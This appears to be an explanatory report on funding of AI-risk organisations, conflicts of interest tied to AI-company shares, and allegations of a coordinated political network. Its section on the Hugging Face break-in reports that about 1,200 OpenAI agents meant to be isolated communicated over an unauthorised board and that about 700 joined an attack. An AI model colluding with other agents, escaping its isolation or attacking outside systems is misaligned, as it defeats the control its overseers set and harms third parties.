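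They also disagreed about why there were so few good projects. If few people who work on the political right know AI policy well, more money won't help much. But people may decide not to start a think tank because they expect its most likely funder to turn them down. A grantmaker would see a shortage of applicants in both cases. Habryka suspected that Open Philanthropy's choices had kept its staff from meeting many of the people who could do this work.

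The October 2025 change could help separate the two explanations. If many more strong applicants have come forward since then, fear of refusal was probably part of the problem. But applications could also have risen because the field was growing quickly and Republicans had taken control in Washington, which gave people more reason to start such groups.

### Instruction, refusal and guesswork

A funder's opinions can affect a recipient's work in three ways. The funder can tell the recipient what to do or refuse to pay for a topic, or the recipient can guess what the funder wants and censor itself.

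There is little evidence that funders directly instruct the organisations they fund. The clearest case of a funder seeking control is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said publicly that it expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the money itself. But OpenAI was an AI developer, and the purpose was to influence its approach to safety. None of the critics here describes a grantmaker telling an AI risk organisation to change a research finding. Such instructions would probably be private, so their absence from public complaints is only weak evidence that funders never give them.

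Refusal to fund work is the best-documented effect of a funder's opinions, because Good Ventures announced its refusals and recipients described their losses. This can distort what the field knows even if nobody changes their mind or writes anything they don't believe, since outsiders may mistake a shortage of research on a question for a sign that the question is unimportant.

The evidence for self-censorship is mostly testimony. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of Cambridge criticised the study of existential risk for relying on a narrow set of assumptions held by an unrepresentative group. They said that some people who read drafts, including senior scholars, had urged them not to publish because it might offend funders and cost the pair or their institutions funding. Cremer and Kemp published anyway, and said they didn't know whether the fears were justified. They also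 said that other readers from the movement had engaged generously and improved the paper.

Their account is good evidence that some people in the field feared for their funding, but not that a funder would have punished the critique. Habryka, who has called Good Ventures' grants harmful overall, accepted in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics, but thought Good Ventures was much less willing.

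Fear can silence people even if they think punishment is unlikely. Suppose an organisation gets $3.2 million of its $4 million budget from one funder. If its director thinks there is a 5% chance that a critical paper would cost it that money, the expected loss is $160,000. The director may decide that the paper isn't worth the risk. The funder then has no chance to show that it would have tolerated the paper.

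The director may also guess wrongly about what the funder thinks. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view on AI risk, and that even its AI staff disagreed a good deal about which grants were good enough to recommend. He has believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under conditions close to today's would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is less sure once he takes other people's views into account. A researcher who softened a warning to please a funder they assumed was calm might have been writing for someone more worried than the researcher was.

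Better explanations from funders would reduce the guessing, but Moskovitz found that each explanation led to more argument and said he would "choose to be less legible instead". When Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. That admission went against his interest, but it again relied on Habryka's impression of the staff. More recently, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a 2026 recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which gives other recipients a better reason to be careful.

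People can also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to grants. Someone who replied to Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared that talking openly would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of a confidential event, so outsiders can't check it. If it is accurate, some of the field's apparent calm came from a worry about speeding up AI development.

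A survey could separate these motives better than more anecdotes could. Researchers could ask staff whether they have ever dropped a topic or softened a conclusion, and why, then compare organisations that get 80% of their money from one funder with those that get 20%. If self-censorship were equally common in both groups, dependence on one funder would probably not be its main cause.

### Whether more funders would help

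New funders help most when an organisation needs only one of them to say yes. Suppose each funder has a 60% chance of refusing to fund a given topic. With three funders, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.6³, or about 22%, if they decide independently, but it is still 60% if they all follow the same adviser.

An organisation that needs money from all three is in a worse position. If a critical report has a 20% chance of offending each funder, the chance that it offends at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The organisation would lose less money if one funder left, but it would have more funders to avoid offending. Having several funders therefore protects a small project that any one of them could support better than a large organisation that needs several grants to cover its budget.

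Since 2024, other funders have filled some of the gaps left by Good Ventures, but not all. When Good Ventures withdrew, the Navigation Fund promised to support Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026, but the group's other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than $19 million in its 2024 round, against a target of $5 million to $15 million, partly because Good Ventures wouldn't support so many good projects. Todd said this still wasn't enough to fill the gaps. The same fund has since refused to forward some grants that it feared would inflame public debate, so its recipients have different preferences to consider.

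New donors may not bring different opinions if they hire the same advisers as existing donors. Habryka argued in 2024 that anyone planning to give more than about $200 million should set up a separate organisation, because Open Philanthropy's staff would keep protecting Good Ventures' reputation even when spending someone else's money. Moskovitz hoped that new donors would bring different opinions. He said he had power over Open Philanthropy only because it lacked other donors, and that he would be happy to leave its board.

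By 2026 Moskovitz was backing Habryka's Lightcone Commons, which suggests that criticising him does not end all chance of funding. But Habryka was unusually free to speak, because he had already lost much of his funding from Good Ventures and had Tallinn's support. A junior researcher with one grant and no other donor would be taking a much bigger risk.

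## Money from AI companies and their shareholders

A funder of AI risk work may also have a financial stake in AI companies. A conflict of interest exists when someone's private gain could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Suppose a non-profit that tests an AI company's new model gets most of its budget from people who own shares in that company. A report that the model is dangerous could cost those shareholders money and make them less willing to renew the grant. If the report is favourable, outsiders can't tell whether the risk of losing the grant influenced the testers.

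More organisations are likely to face this conflict soon, because AI shares are making people who already worry about AI risk very rich. The largest group of these people works at Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026.

### How the money reaches the field

| Channel | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | A company pays an outside group for a piece of work | OpenAI paid Epoch AI for a mathematics test |
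| Free access and computing | A company lets outsiders use its models, records or computers | OpenAI let two non-profits investigate the Hugging Face break-in |
| A fund that holds company shares | The fund makes grants as it sells shares | The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI |
| Founders' gifts | Founders give away shares or the money from selling them | Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth |
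| Employees' gifts | Staff do the same on a smaller scale | Anthropic adds to the shares that staff donate |
| Donors' investments | Someone who funds the field also owns part of an AI company | Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 |

Access to an AI company's models and premises can matter to a testing group as much as money. A group that loses a donor can look for another, but only the company can let it examine an unreleased model. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the break-in, for which they needed OpenAI's permission.

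Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. Reuters' *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) reports that the company said in October 2026 it would commit 5% of its shares to public benefit. At the listing price, those shares would be worth between $55 billion and $75 billion, depending on whether the total includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued.

### What the founders' pledge is worth

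In February 2026 a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* used that figure to value the founders' pledge. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Forbes had estimated that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, so the sum is:

$380 billion × 1.8% × 80% × 7 founders = $38.3 billion

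Transformer's own total is $37.8 billion, because it rounded each founder's pledge down to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven. If the company's value halved to $190 billion, the pledges would be worth about $19 billion, even if every founder kept their promise.

The value has since risen instead. The founders each own between 231 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.68 billion in total, according to the prospectus figures in Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. The listing price was $83 a share (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), and the shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

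| Anthropic's value or share price | Founders' shares, $ billion | 80% pledge, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| $380 billion, February 2026 | 48 | 38 |
| $190 billion, half of that | 24 | 19 |
| $83 a share, listing price | 140 | 112 |
| $111.50 a share, first trade | 188 | 150 |
| $97 a share, first day's close | 163 | 131 |
| $41.50 a share, half the listing price | 70 | 56 |

The pledge lost almost $20 billion in value between the first trade and the close, more than ten times what the field's main grantmakers expect to give in 2026.

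The founders can't turn most of this into grants yet. They may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell, and most other shareholders up to 180 days. Ordinary employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day, but WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many of the 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. An organisation that hired staff now in the hope of these gifts would be relying on next year's share price.

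### The projection of $37 billion a year

The figure of about $40 billion a year in new giving, which Berger repeated to Smith, comes from a short calculation. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three holdings at the valuations of May 2026:

| Source | Calculation | Charitable assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | about $220 billion |
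| Anthropic's founders | 80% of 13% of $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Adjusted from an older estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion | about $60 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $370 billion** |

She assumed that the owners would spend 10% of this each year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the owners spent 15%, she thought the total could approach $100 billion. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion hosted by the magazine Asterisk in July, Berger called the assumptions reasonable but said that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests.

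The spending rate is the easiest assumption to dispute. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger, said that even rich people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. *What if the third wave is a puddle*, a post on the EA Forum, cites a similar figure of 1.2% from Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly. At 1.5%, the $370 billion would produce less than $6 billion a year.

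That rate is probably too low for this money. It is the rate for rich people in general, including many who never promised to give anything away, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's assets already belong to a charity. Berger suspects that the foundation will eventually have to pay out 5% of its assets a year, as American private foundations must. If it did, and Anthropic's founders and staff gave 1.5%, the total would be about $13 billion.

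Reich also worried about donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that these accounts pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich answered that some accounts could still pay out nothing for decades.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI risk organisations. If they received a twentieth of $37 billion, their funding would roughly double from its 2026 level. A twentieth of $13 billion would raise it by about a third. Part of the money may come later than Ransohoff expected, because allAfrica's *Could Donated AI Wealth Plug SA's HIV Spending Gap?* reports that OpenAI now expects to list its shares in 2027.

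### Scrutiny that depends on share prices

Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving eight months before it helped investigate OpenAI's agents. The Next Web says the next large donations to groups like Redwood will come from shares in the companies they examine. It argues that independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and that a crash in AI shares would therefore cut the money for checking AI systems just as the case for checking them grew stronger.

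Whether the case would grow stronger depends on why the shares crashed. If they crashed because progress in AI had stalled, there would be fewer dangerous new models to check. A crash after a serious accident would be much worse, because the field would have more to investigate and less money to do it.

The argument is still mostly a forecast. Redwood's grant came from a grantmaker that has been funded mainly by a Facebook fortune. Donors can weaken the link by selling shares early and paying for several years at once. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer that even if AI shares collapsed, gifts that Anthropic's staff had already made would not be reclaimed as FTX's were, because the staff had earned their shares legitimately.

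Some grantmakers are already spending more because they expect this money. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are speeding up their giving partly because they expect more money from Good Ventures and other funders. That commitment is for global health, but if grantmakers apply the same reasoning to AI, AI risk organisations could grow to a size that only the new donors can support.

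A budget that depends on share prices doesn't give any one organisation much reason to hide bad news. Suppose a group has a budget of $4 million, and all its income rises and falls with Anthropic's shares. If it publishes a report that lowers the share price by 1%, it will lose about $40,000 a year. If the report offends a donor who provides a quarter of its budget, it could lose $1 million. As with any group that relies on large donors, the main danger to its independence is how a few people might react.

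### Whether the money softens criticism or pays for alarm

Some critics expect this money to soften criticism of AI companies, because recipients won't want to upset their donors. Others, such as Weiss-Blatt and Ng, expect the opposite, because they think the companies profit from alarm, which can make their products sound powerful or bring in rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

| Evidence | If the money softens criticism | If companies profit from alarm |
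|---|---|---|
| Grants | Groups that want to stop AI development get little | Companies and shareholders pay for frightening publicity |
| Reports about one company | Groups with money from that company are milder than others | No clear prediction |
| Statements to investors | No clear prediction | Companies stress how dangerous their technology could become |
| Regulation | Recipients prefer voluntary or light rules | Companies ask for rules that burden smaller rivals |

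Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. One reason for the suspicion is that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger denies the charge, and told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The refusal alone doesn't establish the motive, since a funder with no AI shares might also refuse because it doubted that protests work.

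Jaan Tallinn's giving fits less well with the idea that shareholders protect their investments. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), yet Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his funding priorities. Any of these could make an AI company less profitable. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round, put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The evaluators advising on their donations include Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to halt the largest training runs.

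Anthropic's staff may not follow their example. Tallinn was worried about AI long before he invested, and he doesn't work for the company. Its employees have probably decided that building advanced AI is acceptable, and may see little point in funding a campaign to stop it.

Redwood and METR helped to publish an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents, which is evidence against a general reluctance to criticise AI companies. The evidence is weak, because their donors' obvious ties to an AI company are to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. A better test would compare what groups with many Anthropic donors write about similar failures at Anthropic and OpenAI.

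Anthropic has recognised the problem. In February 2026 it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, to require that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on the update, noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits most likely to do the reviews. Those non-profits could therefore depend on Anthropic shareholders for funding even if they owned no shares themselves.

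**Statements to investors.** Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the document mentioned new bioweapons and AI that people can't control, alongside an opportunity it suggested was worth $40 trillion. Companies have to warn investors about serious risks, so these warnings are poor evidence that Anthropic was using danger to sell shares.

After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mowshowitz is very worried about AI and might think that of any AI company's prospectus. If he is right, Anthropic thought investors would prefer a company that seemed normal to one that seemed frightening. It may still expect customers or governments to react differently to warnings about AI.

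On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of AI misuse and loss of control and promised careful development, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That message advertises the company as trustworthy, and it works best if people believe the danger is real but think Anthropic can handle it.

Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A company could take this position either to hold back its rivals or because it sincerely believed that slowing down alone would let a less careful competitor get ahead.

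Both predictions could be partly true, because a company can benefit from general talk about powerful AI and still dislike a report that its own model deceived a tester. In that case, the company's money would do most harm by steering organisations towards broad warnings and away from findings about particular products. On present evidence, the concern about softened criticism deserves more attention, because donations from Anthropic's founders and staff are only beginning and there is little sign that AI companies pay outside groups to frighten people. The Alignment Project, which Anthropic and OpenAI help to fund, pays for research.

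### Donors with ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy has also given money to an AI company, granting OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz had backed AI companies before it was obvious they would make money.

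The grant gave the couple no financial interest in OpenAI, since neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in it. Karnofsky had a more serious, personal conflict, because he was helping to decide on a large grant to his future brother-in-law's employer. Disclosure let outsiders take this into account, but they still couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant to strangers.

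Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, created a financial interest. Tuna said the couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, both to direct any large return to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The move means that the couple no longer expect to get richer if Anthropic succeeds. But their philanthropy still would, and the people who run it could still prefer policies that help the company. That interest has probably grown, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its listing. If the vehicle has kept its whole stake, that stake is probably now worth billions of dollars, even after allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued.

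Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule in October 2026 for its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Manifund reports that the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The Against Malaria Foundation says Coefficient Giving expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027, but nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

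This is a better safeguard than a non-profit vehicle that the donors control, because gains in the share price pay for nets instead of more of the donors' own grants. But it works fully only if the shares don't replace money Coefficient Giving would have given anyway. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving as a supporter for 15 years. If the charity received $200 million from shares and Coefficient Giving then cut its planned cash grants to it by the same amount, Coefficient Giving would have as much to spend elsewhere as if it had kept the shares.

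### Paying for tests, or refusing the money

Epoch AI's handling of its mathematics test, FrontierMath, is the clearest case of an organisation failing to disclose company money. Epoch released the test, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems, in November 2024. It didn't reveal that OpenAI had funded the test until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying.

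Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word that it was keeping it.

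In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported. The released model was different, and Epoch used different settings and an updated set of problems, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's publication of the lower score suggests that OpenAI's funding hadn't made it unwilling to embarrass the company. But keeping the funding secret gave people a reason to doubt the test itself.

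METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to their models and free computing power. No company can therefore threaten to withhold a fee over a bad result, but a company could still refuse to let METR test its next model. A group that bans company payments could also still depend on donations from the company's staff.

The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and from their employees. Manifund's description of the rule doesn't mention outside investors, so the rule might not exclude someone like Tallinn. It does prevent Astralis from approaching Anthropic's 5,300 employees just as many of them are about to become able to give, a drawback few other funders have accepted.

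## The charge of a coordinated political network

Some critics go beyond alleging a conflict of interest and say the field's donors, researchers and campaigners secretly work together to frighten the public and legislators into regulating AI. Most of these critics show only weaker links, such as a shared donor, and treat them as proof of secret coordination.

| Connection | What it means | Evidence that would show it |
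|---|---|---|
| Shared funder | Two groups get money from the same source | Grant lists and tax filings |
| Shared beliefs | Their staff think alike, whoever pays them | What they wrote before they had any contact |
| Open coalition | They act together and say so | A joint letter that names its organisers |
| Covert coordination presented as independent voices | They agree on a message or its timing and hide this from the audience | Messages, contracts, payments, or testimony from someone who took part |

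Groups can have any one of these connections without the others. Suppose 20 groups worry that AI systems will learn to hack, and then an AI system breaks into a company. All 20 will probably comment that week in similar words, even if none has spoken to the others. Similar statements made around the same time are therefore weak evidence of a secret plan.

Open coalitions are a normal part of politics. Covert coordination is deceptive because it makes one repeated warning look like several independent ones, which people reasonably find more worrying.

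### Fellows, drafters and subpoenas

In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon fellowship, which places people who know about technology in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Fellows whose salaries it funded had gone to work in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees most involved in AI rules. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing them.

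The report documented a shared funder, and Horizon listed many of the placements on its own website. There was still a conflict of interest, because a donor with strong views on AI was paying people who worked for the legislators writing the rules. AI companies were in a similar position. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had helped to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific society.

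*DC vs. Silicon Valley* went further and described a "small army" of effective altruists dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. Fellowships show that people had access to policymakers, but not how much they changed policy. By September 2026 the White House was attacking them, so whatever influence they had there didn't last.

Politico's other main example was RAND, a large research organisation that advises the American government. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and its staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped, and it defended the independence of its research. The White House could have avoided much of the suspicion by naming the outsiders who worked on the order and disclosing who funded them.

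In the same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a government AI safety institute and planned to fund outside research. They complained that findings in AI safety were often "self-referential" and hadn't gone through enough expert criticism. NIST said it was considering ways to award the money competitively and had made no decisions. The complaint was about the quality of the research, and researchers who share beliefs can end up citing mainly one another without planning to.

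In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI looked for evidence of covert coordination. It subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, demanding documents to find out who funded them and whether Musk was behind them. OpenAI said its questions were fair because Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said Musk didn't fund the group and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, also denied having any money from Musk.

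Messages and payments are the right evidence, but demands for them are expensive for a small group to answer and can discourage others from speaking. OpenAI published nothing at the time that showed Musk directing either organisation. Musk was distantly linked to Encode, because he gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in 2015 and FLI later supported Encode, but a ten-year-old gift to one group is very poor evidence of control over another.

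### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, gave the charge its best-known name. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he also accused it of "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies shape rules to suit themselves.

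A $1 billion total is believable if it covers several years of grants, since the field's main grantmakers gave $566 million in 2025 alone. But the total shows only how much donors spent, and the recipients might have had no common plan.

The charge became government policy, or close to it, in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News there was "no doubt this is a coordinated campaign to scare people". His evidence, in the remarks quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), was how much the movement was spending in Washington.

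Newspapers joined in. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge about funding. The New York Post ran a story about Nate Soares's romantic partner that, according to Mother Jones, barely discussed his work on AI.

A memo attacking effective altruism then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained it and found that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there. Some later reports therefore gave it too much authority by calling it a "White House memo". The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "shrimp over families". A section called "The Anthropic knot" described the ties between the movement and Anthropic's founders, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky.

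Days later, opponents of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent the White House a hostile brief about him before he had dinner with Trump. Curi (2026) reported in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* that the brief's origin was unclear.

Before the attacks, both Amodeis had said that they weren't effective altruists. Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders did come from the movement, but those ties show friendship, marriage and shared beliefs more than a political plan. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that equating the movement with AI safety would be false, because global health had received much more of its money for many years.

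In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to people who call effective altruism a cult, but it doesn't address whether the movement's AI groups coordinate.

Sacks also said that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent, and that professional auditors rather than non-profits should check AI companies. Brad Carson, co-founder of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful regulation, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which relayed a Washington Post report.

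### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a detailed version of the charge in October 2026. It covered what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage (both August 2026).

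Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research then investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR and Redwood are not the only sources for the basic facts. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first. OpenAI, which had good reason to play it down, published its own report on the same day as the outside investigators.

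### Checking the Stanford Review's facts

The Stanford Review claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. It lists what happened after the break-in:

- On 23 July two members of Congress introduced bills on AI.
- On 28 July 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a slower pace of automated AI development.
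- On 26 August METR and Redwood published their report.
- About two weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.
- On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown.

Several details of the article are wrong or incomplete.

| The Stanford Review's claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| More than 1,200 agents colluded to escape and break in | METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack |
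| OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 21 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn is one of several founders of FLI, whose president is Max Tegmark. He pays for the fund's grants, but Ethan Ashkie runs the company that organises them |
| The two members of Congress took donations from Anthropic | Companies can't legally give to federal candidates' campaigns, so the money must have come from employees or a committee they fund |
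| Page Hedley, who helps to lead a group behind the letter, used to work at Longview, which received $17.9 million from FTX's fund | FTX collapsed in 2022, and Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025 |

The general picture of overlapping ties is accurate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported Redwood and Encode, and METR lists it among its funders. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving, where Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, used to work. The article documents a shared funder and shared beliefs.

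The Stanford Review article also documents an open coalition. It quotes a public acknowledgement that the employees' letter had "organizational support" from Encode and another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards, so the organisers hadn't hidden this. The article doesn't mention that Guidelight's two leaders had also worked at OpenAI. Their time there is a simpler explanation of how they knew employees who might sign.

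The personal ties are weak evidence of a secret plan. The Stanford Review found that seven people at these organisations had links to effective altruism, sometimes including an account on the EA Forum, which anyone can open. If 90% of people who work at AI risk organisations have a link like these, the chance that seven picked at random would all have one is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If a secret plan had used only insiders, the chance would be 100%. Seven links would therefore be only about twice as likely with a plan as without one, and the real difference is smaller because the Stanford Review chose whom to write about. The article also includes an executive's past romantic relationship, which is irrelevant.

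### From ties to a secret plan

The best evidence of coordination concerns Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027*, and Calvin.

They could have looked for the account after reading the interview, but Coxon or someone he knew had probably told them in advance. If so, people planned the publicity for one resignation. Journalists often agree beforehand when they will publish an interview, and someone who resigns to give a warning wants people to hear it.

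Encode would have been coordinating covertly if it had written Coxon's statement or arranged his interviews and then presented itself as a bystander. The Stanford Review has no messages, payments or witnesses to show that Encode did this. The timing also doesn't connect METR or Redwood to his resignation.

The order of events is also weak evidence of coordination. The Stanford Review itself calls the break-in a "standalone cybersecurity incident", so it doesn't claim that anyone staged it. A serious accident would lead worried legislators to introduce bills, worried employees to sign letters and investigators to publish reports, whether or not they had agreed on a plan. Some of them probably had proposals ready, as campaigners on any subject do.

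Some of the events would also be strange choices for a campaign that served Anthropic. Two months before Anthropic went public, Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, although all three companies compete with Anthropic and Musk had been fighting OpenAI in court.

Someone could use the same method to allege a plot involving the Stanford Review. Sacks and Joe Lonsdale are both former editors of the paper, and Lonsdale has given money to a political group that opposes strict AI rules. The article also repeats much of what Sacks has been saying. These ties are real and easy to check, but they don't show that either man was involved in the article.

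### What the investigators should have disclosed

The Stanford Review should have paid more attention to Cotra's marriage to Paul Christiano, which it treats as another link to effective altruism. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If this connection affected the investigation, it would have made the report more favourable to OpenAI, the opposite of what the Stanford Review suggests.

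METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers part of the concern, but he might already have been discussing the position during the investigation. Readers would need to know when those discussions began and whether Cotra knew about them.

A full disclosure would also cover who paid for the investigation, whether OpenAI could remove anything from the report, and which funders of METR and Redwood held shares in OpenAI or its rivals. If the investigators showed drafts to campaign groups or agreed on a publication date with them, they should have said so. The disclosure would not need to list everyone's forum accounts and former housemates.

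METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a fund housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of a $38 million project shared with RAND was for METR. The group has fairly strict rules on money and now refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has also described a looser rule, which allowed some of these gifts if they came from junior enough staff and made up less than half of METR's funding. If that was the earlier policy, METR has become stricter.

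The writer Kevin Bass said in a post with nearly 5 million views that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped pay for METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated this without checking it. METR's list of funders includes neither organisation, but the list is incomplete. Moskovitz helped fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, so a small indirect link is possible.

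### Humans First

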